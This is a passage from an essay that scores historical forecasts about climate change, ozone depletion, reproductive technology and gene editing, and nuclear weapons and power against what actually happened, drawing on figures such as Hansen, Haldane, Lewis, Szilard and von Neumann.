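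| Projection | Warming over time | Warming for a given forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | consistent | too high |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | too low | too low |
| Broecker, 1975 | consistent | consistent |
| Hansen and colleagues, 1988, Scenario B | too high | consistent |
| Hansen and colleagues, 1988, Scenario C | too low | too high |
| First IPCC report, 1990 | consistent | consistent |

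The best-known case is James Hansen's 1988 model, which he presented to the US Congress. Scenario B, which he thought perhaps the most plausible of his three, gave about 54% more warming than occurred. Forcing in that scenario grew 27% faster than real forcing, mainly because Hansen's team expected too much methane and too many halocarbons, the family of gases that includes chlorofluorocarbons. After a simple proportional adjustment for this difference, the model's response was still about a fifth too strong, which is within the uncertainty. The wrong inputs explain much of the error, but probably not all of it.

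The increase from ten passes to 14 may slightly overstate how well the models did. Nobody knows past forcing exactly, so the second test has wider margins of error for many of the projections, which makes it easier to pass. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change. The average was 0.69 on both tests.

Some of the early successes were also partly lucky. Several models of the 1970s ignored the delay while the oceans warm and assumed that the air responds to carbon dioxide immediately, so they projected too much warming. They also left out every other greenhouse gas, which had the opposite effect. The two errors nearly cancelled in Mitchell's projection, which has one of the highest temperature scores. RealClimate (2019), a climate scientists' blog, summed up the study by saying that models were getting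 things right "for mostly the right reasons".

Even so, the record is impressive. Scientists in the early 1970s thought the world had been cooling for decades, so a projection of warming went against the recent trend. Extending the temperature curve would have wrongly predicted more cooling.

Evidence since then has mostly pointed the same way, with some surprises. In 2025 Torbjörn Törnqvist of Tulane University and his colleagues compared the sea-level projection in the IPCC's mid-1990s report with satellite measurements. The report projected a rise of about 8 cm over thirty years, and satellites measured about 9 cm, although the report underestimated how much the ice sheets would melt. In its 2026 edition, AIP reports that the world approached 1.5 °C of warming around 2024, much sooner than expected, and that heat waves, droughts and floods have also worsened sooner than predicted. One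 or two hot years are weak evidence against a model of long-term averages. But global temperature is the easiest thing for these models to predict, so getting it right does not guarantee that they will predict floods well.

### How much would people burn?

Hausfather and colleagues do not expect climate modellers to forecast emissions, which depend on human behaviour, technology, and economic and population growth. The record supports them, since most of the old projections overestimated carbon dioxide, some by as much as 40 parts per million. In some projections it rose up to twice as fast as it actually did. The gas rose faster than Arrhenius and Callendar expected, but not "faster than anyone had expected", as AIP says of this century, because many of the models had projected a faster rise.

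Modellers usually avoid the problem by offering several scenarios. Hansen used a high, a low and an intermediate one. In 2011 researchers published a new standard set, ranging from steep cuts in emissions to continued rapid growth. In the IPCC's central estimates, the lowest scenario led to about 1.6 °C of warming by the end of the century and the highest to about 4.3 °C. These estimates rely on the same physics and differ because the scenarios assume people will emit different amounts.

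Emissions quadrupled over the half-century to 2015, growing about 2.8% a year. After 2015 they rose slowly worldwide and began to fall in the United States and Western Europe. The highest scenario was designed as an extreme, but many people treated it as the likely result of doing nothing. By 2026 the scientists preparing the next set of scenarios had judged emissions that high implausible, because renewable energy had become cheap, governments had adopted climate policies, and emissions had grown more slowly.

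Expected warming fell too. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, the United Nations Environment Programme projected about 3 to 3.5 °C by 2100. In 2025 it projected 2.8 °C under the policies then in force. AIP gives 2.7 °C as the most probable result if governments keep their Paris promises, but adds that warming could be a degree or even two higher. Forests and wetlands, for example, may absorb less carbon as they warm. The physical uncertainty has been small enough for the models to do well over thirty years, but over a century it remains large, even for someone who knows exactly how much fuel people will burn.

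### A warning that people heeded

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, also began as a useful invention and became a global threat, but the outcome was different. Chemists developed them as refrigerants around 1930 because they were not flammable or toxic, as earlier refrigerants could be. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that their chemical stability was dangerous. Almost nothing breaks CFCs down near the ground, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine. Each chlorine atom can destroy thousands of molecules of ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light.

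The warning was right, but nobody had predicted the worst damage, a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica that British scientists reported in 1985. Ice clouds in the polar stratosphere turned out to make chlorine far more destructive. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and later tightened it into a ban on nearly all CFC production. A few companies made most of the world's supply and could develop substitutes, so giving up CFCs was much easier than giving up coal and oil. Scientists now expect ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040, and over Antarctica by about 2066.

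Molina and Rowland forecast a great loss of ozone if release of the gases continued. Governments stopped the release, so the forecast did not fail when the loss never came. In 2009 a NASA-led team simulated a world in which CFC production had kept growing by 3% a year, and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would have been gone by 2065. Nobody can check that figure directly, but chlorine did build up and ozone did decline before the treaty took effect, so the chemistry had already passed a real test.

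A forecaster can use the same defence only with evidence that people acted on the cause named in the warning, and that their action was large enough to matter. Jevons could not use it, because Britain gave up coal for reasons other than fear that it would become expensive. The fall in expected warming since 2011 is harder to judge. Climate policy had some effect and helped to make solar and wind power cheap, but the highest scenario may also have assumed more coal than people would ever have burned.

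## Control over reproduction and heredity: predicting changes to ourselves

Someone predicting the results of control over birth and heredity cannot safely assume that people will stay much the same. Climate forecasters could assume this, though they had to guess how much fuel people would burn. Three British writers took up the subject between 1923 and 1943. J. B. S. Haldane, a biochemist, expected most children to be gestated outside the womb. The philosopher Bertrand Russell feared that governments would use the new powers for their own ends, and C. S. Lewis, a literary scholar, argued that complete control over human nature would leave later generations powerless.

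### Haldane's undergraduate

In February 1923, Haldane read *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future* (published in 1924) to the Heretics, a Cambridge society. He presents his main forecast as an essay by "a rather stupid undergraduate" 150 years later. The student writes that in 1951 two scientists produced the first "ectogenetic" child, grown from egg to birth outside a woman's body. By the student's time, doctors can keep an ovary alive in fluid for twenty years, take an egg each month, fertilise nine out of ten and grow the embryos for nine months. Only a small, select group of men and women become parents this way, and the student credits their superior children with better music and fewer thefts.

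Haldane started from existing experiments. Biologists had moved rabbit embryos from one female to another, and in 1913 Albert Brachet had kept rabbit embryos growing in serum for some days. Haldane thought it remarkable that so few people saw where this might lead. He also thought forecasters were usually too timid. H. G. Wells had predicted in 1902 that aircraft would be of practical use in war by 1950, and had expected people to laugh at him.

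| Haldane's prediction | His date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First child grown entirely outside the womb | 1951 | Not yet; the first birth after fertilisation outside the body came in 1978 |
| The Pope condemns the practice | 1960 | The Vatican condemned in vitro fertilisation in 1987 |
| France produces 60,000 such children a year | 1968 | None |
| Fewer than 30% of British children are "born of woman" | about 2073 | Open, but nowhere near |
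| Deaths exceed births in most "civilised" countries | by 1951 | Wrong then, during the baby boom; true of much of Europe in the 2020s |
| Infectious disease practically disappears worldwide | soon after 1958, later in parts of India | Smallpox had gone by 1980; malaria, tuberculosis and many others remain |
| Sugar and starch cost about as little as sawdust | by 2023 | Wrong |
| Chemists make the ovarian hormone that women lose at menopause, and so prolong their youth | none given | Chemists isolated an oestrogen in 1929; hormones relieve symptoms but do not stop ageing |
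| Nobody is behind the front line in the next world war | the next war | Largely right |

Many of these dates come from a story, and Haldane called exact prophecy almost hopeless, so an error of ten years should not count for much. The errors about ectogenesis are much larger. He did say in his own voice that it was neither impossible nor improbable, and that biologists would probably proceed on roughly these lines.

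His reasoning failed when he went from keeping an embryo alive in serum for a few days to growing one for nine months. A very young embryo can live on the fluid around it, but a larger one needs a placenta to supply oxygen and food. Scientists have not solved this problem in a century, though those in the story solve it in four years.

He was too cautious in other predictions. He thought windmills, with liquid hydrogen to store their energy, might supply England's power in four hundred years, but wind became a major source of British electricity within one hundred. He also doubted that anyone would ever make money from artificial radioactivity.

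### The pill and in vitro fertilisation

Haldane's student also says that people finished separating sex from reproduction in the twentieth century. This is the best of the forecasts about reproduction, although this happened without artificial wombs. In 1960 American regulators approved the contraceptive pill, which gave women a reliable way to have sex without conceiving. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) then let people conceive without sex. Doctors fertilise an egg in a laboratory dish and place the embryo in a woman's womb. Louise Brown, the first child conceived this way, was born in England in July 1978.

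*Total IVF births soar to more than 13 million* (Lyne, 2025) reports an estimate of 10 to 13 million IVF births between 1978 and 2018. Preliminary figures bring the total to 13 to 17 million by 2024. About 900,000 babies a year are now born through IVF, less than 1% of the world's births. Most people who can conceive through sex still do, so relatively few make full use of the option to separate sex from reproduction.

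The share is much higher where governments help to pay. In Australia, one baby in 16 now comes from IVF. Haldane's 60,000 children would have been about 7% of French births in 1968, so Australia has nearly reached the share he imagined for France, half a century later than he imagined it. Unlike in his prediction, the mothers still carry the babies.

Haldane also foresaw that countries might use reproductive technology to raise low birth rates. In his imagined future, France turned to ectogenesis when births had fallen below deaths. The World Health Organization (WHO) reports that policy-makers in countries with low birth rates are now exploring whether assisted reproduction could raise them. Georgina Chambers, one of the researchers behind the count of IVF births, told Lyne that IVF makes only a small difference to birth rates. A cycle that a woman starts at 35 leads to a birth about 30%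 of the time, compared with 10% at 42. Chambers thinks IVF may even lower birth rates, because people put off having children when they expect it to work for them later. People with early hopes for the motor car also overlooked this kind of response.

### How far artificial wombs have come

The nearest thing to Haldane's device is a life-support system for extremely premature babies. One under development in Barcelona keeps the fetus in a capsule of synthetic amniotic fluid, while an artificial placenta supplies oxygen and nutrients through the umbilical cord, so that the lungs can mature before they have to breathe air. According to Onda Cero's *Así funciona la placenta artificial que busca evitar secuelas en prematuros extremos*, the most critical moment is the transfer from the mother, because the cord naturally closes when exposed to the outside environment.

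El Periódico's *La investigación fetal avanza en Barcelona* (2026) reports that a Barcelona team has kept sheep fetuses alive for 21 days and that a Philadelphia team has reached 28 days, about a fifth of a sheep's pregnancy. One of the Barcelona sheep, Gaia, was 13 months old in July 2026 and had developed normally. El Español's *La incubadora líquida que reproduce las funciones del útero materno para neonatos* (2026) reports that the first human trial, for babies born between 22 and 26 weeks, is planned to start in late 2028 or early 2029.

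Most countries that permit research on human embryos allow it only for the first 14 days after fertilisation. Doctors count pregnancy from the mother's last period, so a baby born at 22 weeks is about 20 weeks past fertilisation. Even if the trial succeeds, there will still be about 18 weeks in which only a woman's body can sustain a human pregnancy, and neither team is trying to close that gap.

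### Russell and the average official

Russell's *Icarus or The Future of Science* (1924) answered Haldane within a year. Russell did not dispute the biology, but he feared that those in power would use science to increase their power, whereas Haldane had hoped it would make people happy. He argued that reformers imagine people like themselves administering their reforms, but once a reform is achieved, the average citizen administers it. Eugenics, the attempt to improve human heredity by controlling who has children, would therefore produce the kind of person the average official wanted.

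Russell said he was suggesting possibilities, not making prophecies, but some of them came true. He supposed that governments would acquire the right to sterilise people, beginning with those they called imbeciles and gradually adding epileptics, alcoholics and rebels. Several American states already had sterilisation laws. Germany passed one in 1933 that covered conditions including epilepsy and severe alcoholism, and its doctors sterilised about 400,000 people. Russell also expected that parents who could choose a child's sex would have too many boys. By the 2000s, after scans and selective abortion had become common, China was recording nearly 120 newborn boys for every 100 girls, compared with a natural figure of about 105.

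Those Chinese parents, not their government, made the choice, and Russell had noticed something similar in France. He wrote that Frenchmen collectively wanted a populous France that could win wars but individually wanted small families, and that they had acted on the individual wish. He expected birth control to give most white nations a stationary population within fifty years. By the mid-1970s, birth rates in much of Western Europe were too low to replace the population in the long run, though most of these countries were still growing. His fear that other peoples would keep multiplying and eventually exterminate the whites was wrong, since birth rates later fell across most of the world.

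Russell's remark about French families has been a better guide to reproductive technology than his general thesis. The main users of the pill and IVF have been couples trying to avoid or have a child. Governments have mostly decided what to allow and what to pay for, which gives them some power, but much less than he feared.

### Selecting and editing embryos

If one parent carries a harmful mutation, an IVF clinic can test several embryos and transfer one without it. Some companies now also screen embryos for traits such as height and IQ, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). Vernor Vinge, who wrote about the Singularity, counted biological improvement among the possible routes to greater-than-human intelligence. Embryo selection is a weak tool for that purpose because parents can only choose from the few embryos they have produced.

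Sometimes prospective parents have no embryo without the harmful mutation to pick. Nicole Ezra, whom NPR interviewed, has an inherited condition that fills the gut with growths that can turn cancerous. Surgeons removed most of her large intestine when she was 13. After several rounds of IVF she had one embryo without the mutation, and she lost that pregnancy. Editing would in principle let her use the embryos that carry the mutation.

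In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls from embryos that he said he had edited to resist HIV. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Hunt (2026) explains in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* that one danger comes from the method He Jiankui used, CRISPR-Cas9. It cuts both strands of the DNA, which in embryos can cause large unintended changes or even the loss of a whole chromosome. A newer method called base editing changes a single letter without cutting both strands.

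In June 2026 two teams reported using base editing on human embryos in the laboratory with much less damage to the chromosomes. Both teams still found embryos in which only some cells carried the intended change, as well as unintended changes to other genes. *A New Gene Editing Technique May Reduce Some CRISPR Risks* (Hurt, 2026) reports that Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University wrote that clinical use "remains premature". Laurie Zoloth, an ethicist at the University of Chicago, said that testing the technique in pregnancy requires an actual pregnancy and a child. Even after a successful first birth, any effects in old age or on grandchildren would remain unknown for decades.

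Seventy countries prohibit this kind of editing as too dangerous, and American regulators are not allowed to consider applications to try it. Companies are working on it anyway. Cathy Tie co-founded Manhattan Genomics, which closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, according to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*, and then started Origin Genomics. She says she wants only to prevent disease. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at Berkeley, thinks the companies are not being honest and that their real business is improving babies. Undark also describes a 2025 meeting in Berkeley where people interested in smarter and stronger children met investors and scientists, so there is at least some demand for such improvements.

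### Lewis's argument

Lewis was writing long before any of this, but his argument does not depend on a particular technique. In the third and last lecture of C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he asks who holds what people call man's power over nature. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A passenger who pays for a flight has not become powerful, because the people who own or license the aircraft can refuse to carry him. Others can also drop bombs on him from one. Lewis concludes that man's power over nature is really "a power exercised by some men over other men with Nature as its instrument".
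2. Some of those other people have not been born yet. Contraception denies them existence, and selective breeding makes them what an earlier generation preferred, without asking them.
3. If one generation gained the power to make its descendants whatever it pleased, all later generations would therefore be weaker. They might own wonderful machines, but their ancestors would have settled how they were to use them.
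4. Within that generation a few hundred planners, whom he calls the Conditioners, would hold the power. Teachers of the past passed on a morality that they obeyed themselves. The Conditioners would decide what morality to produce in others, so they could not appeal to duty in making the decision, because whether people should go on feeling any duty is one of the things they have to decide.
5. With no standard left, they would act on whatever impulse was strongest. Their impulses come from heredity, digestion and the weather, so in the end nature would rule everyone.

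Russell had jokingly raised a similar problem. He imagined physiologists injecting the world's rulers with a drug that made them kind, but said the physiologists would have to take it themselves first. Otherwise, they would prefer to gain titles and fortunes by selling injections that induced military ferocity.

The first two steps are well supported. Legislators in 70 countries withhold embryo editing from couples who might want it, and many others may be unable to afford it. Ellen Wright Clayton, a physician and lawyer at Vanderbilt University, told Hurt that she expects only the wealthy to get such treatments. An embryo cannot consent to being edited, and an edited person's children may inherit the change.

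But the descendants need not end up weaker. Suppose doctors learn to edit embryos safely, and Ezra has a daughter without the mutation. Her parents have exercised power over her, but she has kept her large intestine and can do more with her life than her mother could at the same age. Later generations will also have better tools, so they may be able to reverse a change they dislike. Lewis's argument is stronger when the change affects what people want, because a generation bred to be obedient might never wish to reverse it.

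Lewis's few hundred planners have not appeared. Millions of couples make decisions about IVF for their own reasons, and a regulator who refuses permission in one country cannot stop a clinic in another. Some danger remains, since Chinese parents produced a lasting shortage of girls without any planner to coordinate them, but the outcome is less like a design. Lewis credited the obstinacy of real mothers and children with defeating earlier schemes of education, and his prediction depended on an "irresistible" technique that could overcome it. The errors in the embryos of 2026 suggest that no one is close to having such a technique.

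The most doubtful step in Lewis's argument is the one from controlling values to having none. A mother who learns that hormones strengthen her love for her baby does not stop loving the baby or lose her reason to feed it. Likewise, someone deciding what values to give the next generation can use the values she already has, as parents do. Lewis anticipates this reply and says that people who still accept duty have not completed the conquest of human nature, so his conclusion does not apply to them. That saves the argument but limits its prediction to people who have given up every value except their own impulses, and Lewis gives little reason to think that gaining biological power would make people do so.

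### When the judges change too

Russell noted that science can affect people by helping them get what they want or by changing their outlook. He almost wholly ignored changes in outlook to keep his subject manageable. Haldane tried to predict them, and wrote that a biological invention tends to begin "as a perversion" and end as a ritual. For example, someone who had never heard of dairying would find it disgusting to drink a secretion squeezed from a cow, yet by Haldane's time people thought it slightly improper to milk one by electricity.

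Opinion on IVF has broadly followed the rule. In 1969, before IVF had produced a child, a Harris poll found that most Americans thought it was against God's will. In August 1978, within weeks of Louise Brown's birth, Gallup found that 60% of Americans favoured IVF and 28% opposed it. In 2024, 82% told Gallup that IVF was morally acceptable and 10% that it was morally wrong.

The pollsters asked different questions, so the figures do not measure one steady trend. Some people may also have changed their minds about the facts rather than their values. A woman who opposed IVF in 1969 because she expected deformed babies, and accepted it once she saw a healthy one, would have had the same values throughout. Even though IVF is now familiar, Americans remain divided on destroying spare embryos. In the same 2024 survey, 49% called it acceptable and 43% called it wrong.

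A forecaster who relied on the opinions of 1969 could easily have underestimated how many people would use IVF and counted millions of IVF births as a moral disaster, when most people now see them as a benefit. She would probably also have overlooked same-sex couples and single women, who account for about 17% of treatment cycles in Australia. Their use of IVF required a change in views about families as well as a new technique.

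A forecaster can know that values will change without knowing which way. Haldane expected people to come to accept both artificial wombs and the selection of parents, but opinion on eugenics moved the other way. In the 1920s many educated people considered it a respectable reform, and after the Nazis' crimes most came to see compulsory sterilisation as an abuse. It is just as hard to predict how views of embryo editing will change. Hunt reports a survey on embryo research in which majorities in Britain, the Netherlands and Spain supported genome editing in embryos. Embryo editing could be starting to gain acceptance as IVF did, but a few badly harmed children could reverse this.

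The changes of opinion described so far came from people watching what happened and arguing about it. A technology that acts directly on character would create a worse problem, because it would also change the people who judge the results. Haldane's undergraduate praises the selection of parents, and by his own figures he is probably a product of it. Russell imagined the state giving workers' children injections to make them obedient. If a government did this, a survey forty years later might find nearly everyone satisfied, and anyone who had predicted misery would seem to have been wrong. To score that forecast fairly, one would have to choose between the values people held before the injections and those they held afterwards.

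## Nuclear energy: foreseeing the capability but not its use

Writers imagined atomic bombs thirty years before anyone built one. Most of the people who later tried to predict the effects of the bombs and nuclear power stations were less accurate, even though they knew far more physics.

### From radium to the chain reaction

In the early 1900s Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy found that radioactive atoms turn into other elements and release far more energy than any chemical reaction. Radium releases this energy over thousands of years, and nobody knew how to speed up the release. In popular lectures in Glasgow in 1908, published as *The Interpretation of Radium*, Soddy said that people who learnt to control this energy could make deserts fertile and thaw the poles. Scientific American's 1914 review, *H. G. Wells Envisions Atomic Bomb 30 Years ahead of Time*, traced Wells's new novel,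 *The World Set Free*, to Soddy's book.

Early in the novel a lecturer holds up a small bottle of uranium oxide and says that its atoms contain as much energy as 160 tons of coal. (Splitting them all would release the energy of more than a thousand tons.) A scientist called Holsten makes the crucial discovery in 1933, as the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* recalls. The Nuclear Museum describes the world war that follows in 1956, in which England and France fight Germany and Austria with bombs that go on exploding. The survivors set up a world government. In 1924 Winston Churchill asked whether a bomb the size of an orange might destroy a township, an image that the writer Graham Farmelo credits to Wells, according to the BBC's *Was HG Wells the first to think of the atom bomb?*

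In September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, then probably the most respected nuclear physicist in the world, told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". His colleagues' recent experiments gave him good reason to say this. They had split lithium atoms by firing protons at them. Each hit released more energy than the proton had carried, but many millions of protons missed for every one that hit, so the experiment used far more energy than it produced.

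Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, read a summary of the speech in London. He had read Wells's novel the year before. While crossing a street soon afterwards, he thought of a way round Rutherford's problem. The neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered in Rutherford's laboratory in 1932, has no electric charge, so atomic nuclei do not repel it. If an atom that absorbed one neutron released two, those two could set off two more atoms, which could set off four, and so on. The experimenter would have to supply only the first neutron. About eighty doublings are enough to reach every atom in a kilogram of uranium.

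Szilard did not know which element would behave this way, or whether any would. He tried several without success, and in December 1938 he offered to give up his patent on the idea. That same month, chemists in Berlin found that neutrons split uranium. Even then, Enrico Fermi, who would build the first reactor in 1942, called a chain reaction a "remote possibility". When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said 10%, according to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* (If Anyone Builds It).

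Rutherford was right about the method he knew, but wrong to rule out all others. Jevons had made the same mistake about substitutes for coal. Wells, like Lardner, needed only to believe that the energy was there and that people would want it, not to know how anyone would obtain it. This is a risky way to forecast. Readers remember the guess that came true, but Wells also wrote about a time machine and an invisible man, neither of which has become possible.

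### The arms race

In June 1945, five weeks before the first test of an atomic bomb, seven scientists on the American bomb project, including Szilard, urged their government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. Their report, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), predicted that unless countries agreed on international control, an arms race would begin "not later than the morning after" the first demonstration. It estimated that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw level.

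The Franck Report considered three ways the United States might stay safe and rejected them all. Secrecy would fail because physicists abroad, including in Russia, already understood the basic facts about nuclear power. The United States could not monopolize the world's uranium, because Russia covered a fifth of the Earth's land and almost certainly had some. Greater industrial strength would only give the United States more and bigger bombs, which would not protect its cities from a surprise attack.

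The forecast of an arms race was excellent. It applied only if governments failed to agree on international control, and they did fail. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put a special committee in charge of building a bomb. Soviet scientists tested one in August 1949, a little over four years after the first American test. Spies had given them American designs, without which they might have needed another year or two, so the forecast got the date right partly by luck.

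The second date is harder to score. The Soviet Union tested an early form of hydrogen bomb in 1953, eight years after the report, but in 1955 the United States still had more than ten times as many warheads. The Soviet stockpile did not catch up until the 1970s. Franck and colleagues also underestimated how destructive the weapons would become. Their example of a bomb ten years in the future was equal to 20,000 tons of TNT. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb 750 times as powerful.

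They thought the race was "likely" to lead to war, because a country afraid of losing it would be tempted to strike first, and the victim might be unable to hit back, since aircraft would have to carry the bombs. If control failed, the only effective protection they saw was scattering American industry and city-dwellers so widely that no 500 square miles would be worth attacking. The government never did this, though cars spread the cities out anyway. From the 1960s, both sides could hide missiles in submarines, which a surprise attack would probably miss. This weakened the reason for striking first and is the main thing missing from their argument.

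The Franck Report warned that a surprise atomic attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an international agreement on control of nuclear weapons. The attack happened and no agreement was reached, but it is impossible to check whether the attack was the reason, because Stalin might have refused an agreement anyway.

### Too cheap to meter

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), told an audience of science writers that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". Critics of nuclear power have quoted him ever since. His defenders reply that he meant fusion, which joins light atoms, and that he could not say so because the AEC's fusion programme was still secret.

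Strauss's forecast was very probably about fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, rather than fusion. The historian Thomas Wellock examines the dispute in *Too Cheap to Meter*, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He found nothing in Strauss's papers to suggest that he was secretly referring to fusion, and the speech itself dealt with fission. A few days later, radio reporters asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles", meaning fission reactors. He repeated the forecast, said the day might be close at hand and hoped to live to see it. When he revealed the fusion programme in 1955, he called fusion power a very long-range prospect.

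The forecast was wrong on either reading. Strauss died in 1974, and homes still have electricity meters. Nuclear power supplies only about a tenth of the world's electricity.

Electricity companies saw the mistake at the time. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called the idea "a myth", because fuel was only a small part of a customer's bill. If fuel is a fifth of the bill, free fuel cuts the bill by a fifth. Customers still have to pay for the power station and the wires, and nuclear stations proved expensive to build. William Laurence, a science reporter who attended the speech, expected nuclear fuel to become so cheap that only hydroelectric power could compete, but even fuel that cheap would not have guaranteed this.

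Strauss made other predictions in the same passage that were more accurate. He expected people to live far longer, to travel fast and with little danger, and to know of great regional famines only from history. Life expectancy has risen a good deal and flying has become very safe. Famines are rarer but still occur. He also told the audience that he was speaking only for himself, since a serious government body "ought not to indulge in predictions".

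### Kennedy's warning

In March 1963 there were four nuclear powers: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. President John F. Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 "unless we are successful", according to Time's *Week of Mar. 29, 1963*. He also warned that there might be 15 or 20 by 1975 without an agreement to end nuclear tests, according to the website Real Time 1960s.

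By 1970 China also had nuclear weapons, and Israel had probably built its first bombs in secret, bringing the total to six countries. India tested a device in 1974, and Pakistan and North Korea followed much later. In 2026 there are nine nuclear powers, still fewer than Kennedy feared for 1970.

But Kennedy's prediction was conditional, and governments partly met the condition. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to conduct nuclear tests only underground. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 probably did more to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without them promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. American protection also gave West Germany and Japan less reason to build their own. South Africa later dismantled the six bombs it had made, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

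Kennedy's prediction can therefore be partly defended in the same way as Molina and Rowland's warning about ozone, since governments acted on the danger he named. The defence is weaker in his case because nobody knows how many countries would have built bombs without the treaties. Sweden studied the idea for years and dropped it. Japan and Germany have had the industry and scientists to build a bomb for decades, but neither has built one. Counting the countries able to make a bomb overstates how many will, because a bomb is expensive and may lead neighbouring countries to want one too.

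### Von Neumann and the size of the Earth

In 1955 *Fortune* magazine asked prominent people to imagine America in 1980. The Free Press describes most of the results as cheerful, with one exception by the mathematician John von Neumann, then a member of the Atomic Energy Commission. *Can We Survive Technology?* argued that technology was outgrowing the planet.

He began by observing that faster machines had not mainly saved time. People still reacted and made decisions at much the same speed, so they had used faster transport and communications to run larger operations in the same time, such as governing a continent instead of a province. As long as there was new territory to expand into, the world could absorb the tensions this caused. By 1940, however, even the larger countries of western continental Europe were too small to be adequate military units, and only Russia could survive a major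 defeat. He expected nuclear weapons to soon make existing nations as unstable in war as a nation the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900. The effects of technology now reached across the whole Earth, so there was no room left to expand.

He wrote that such conditions would have led to war in any recent century, but he thought it would be presumptuous to say firmly whether they would do so by 1980. He was bolder about energy, suggesting that in a few decades it might be as free as "the unmetered air", with coal and oil used mainly as raw materials for chemicals. This was as mistaken as Strauss's forecast. He also correctly expected computers to take on much more industrial control and planning.

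His boldest forecast was about climate. He thought that carbon dioxide, whose warming effect Arrhenius had calculated, might already have warmed the world by about 1 °F, but he was more interested in what people could do on purpose. He estimated that if the dust from the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa had stayed in the stratosphere for fifteen years instead of about three, it might have cooled the world by 6 °F. He also thought people could melt ice sheets by spreading a thin coloured layer over them so that they reflected less sunlight, at roughly the cost of building a railway system. He expected such interventions within a few decades and expected governments to find military uses for them.

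Von Neumann was right that power over the climate would tie every country's affairs to every other's, but he expected people to use that power deliberately. Nobody controls the climate in 2026. American forces seeded clouds over South-East Asia between 1967 and 1972 to wash out enemy supply routes, and a 1977 treaty banned hostile uses of such methods. The large change in climate was a side effect of everyday activities such as heating houses and driving to work.

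He did not think governments could solve the problem by banning dangerous technologies. He argued that useful and harmful techniques are too closely related to separate, and that secrecy had kept military science apart for perhaps five years at a time. A ban would have to cover the whole world, and an authority strong enough to enforce it could exist only after countries had settled their conflicts. He would have preferred to abolish war, but doubted that fear of it would last, since the revulsion that followed the First World War had faded within twenty years.

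That left what he called "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". He thought it unreasonable to ask for a complete recipe in advance, because smaller technological changes had already transformed politics and society in ways nobody could work out beforehand, and most first guesses had been wrong. He could specify only the qualities people would need: patience, flexibility and intelligence.

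His first guesses about energy and climate support him. He seems to overstate his case against bans, because the Montreal Protocol ended nearly all production of CFCs and the Non-Proliferation Treaty probably slowed the spread of the bomb. He could fairly reply that both treaties restrict particular products, not the underlying science. His advice is harder to assess because it contains no testable prediction. If war had come by 1980, he could have said that people had made the wrong small decisions.

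The most hopeful answer he could find was that humanity had faced similar tests before and survived them. Many people now say the same about nuclear weapons, but past survival is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Eighty years without a nuclear war

In 1960 the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow told an audience of American scientists that if the arms race continued, some of the bombs would go off within ten years. He called this a certainty. The race continued, but nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945. His forecast therefore gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible.

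Snow was clearly wrong to be certain, but it is much harder to say whether the danger was small. If the chance of nuclear war is the same every year, *p*, then the chance of getting through eighty years without one is (1 − *p*)⁸⁰.

| Chance of nuclear war each year | Chance of eighty years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 2% | 20% |
| 5% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 0.02% |

The decades without nuclear war are strong evidence against a risk of 5% or 10% a year, but much weaker evidence for 0.1% over 1%. Someone who began by thinking these last two equally likely should now favour the lower figure by only about two to one. Yet over the next century, a yearly risk of 0.1% means about a 10% chance of nuclear war, while 1% means about a 63% chance.

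The risk of nuclear war is hard to estimate from the historical record. An insurer can estimate the risk of fire from thousands of houses, but there has been only one nuclear age to observe. Its years are not independent trials, since the same leaders and warning systems lasted through many of them. The risk also varied, and was surely higher in October 1962 than in October 1992. And if a war had killed most people, fewer would be left to ask how likely one was, so survivors are bound to find a fairly reassuring history.

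Those who think the world was lucky point to the close calls. Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even, according to his aide Theodore Sorensen. During the crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm, but another officer might have treated it as a real attack.

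All these crises ended without a nuclear attack, and those who think the risk was low do not attribute that to chance. Petrov doubted the warning partly because a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles. Another officer could have reasoned the same way, and if not, his superiors would still have had to decide whether to launch. The United States accepted a stalemate in Korea and defeat in Vietnam without using nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using them. Leaders who faced nuclear retaliation had even more reason to hold back. After the Cuban crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a direct line to communicate faster in future crises.

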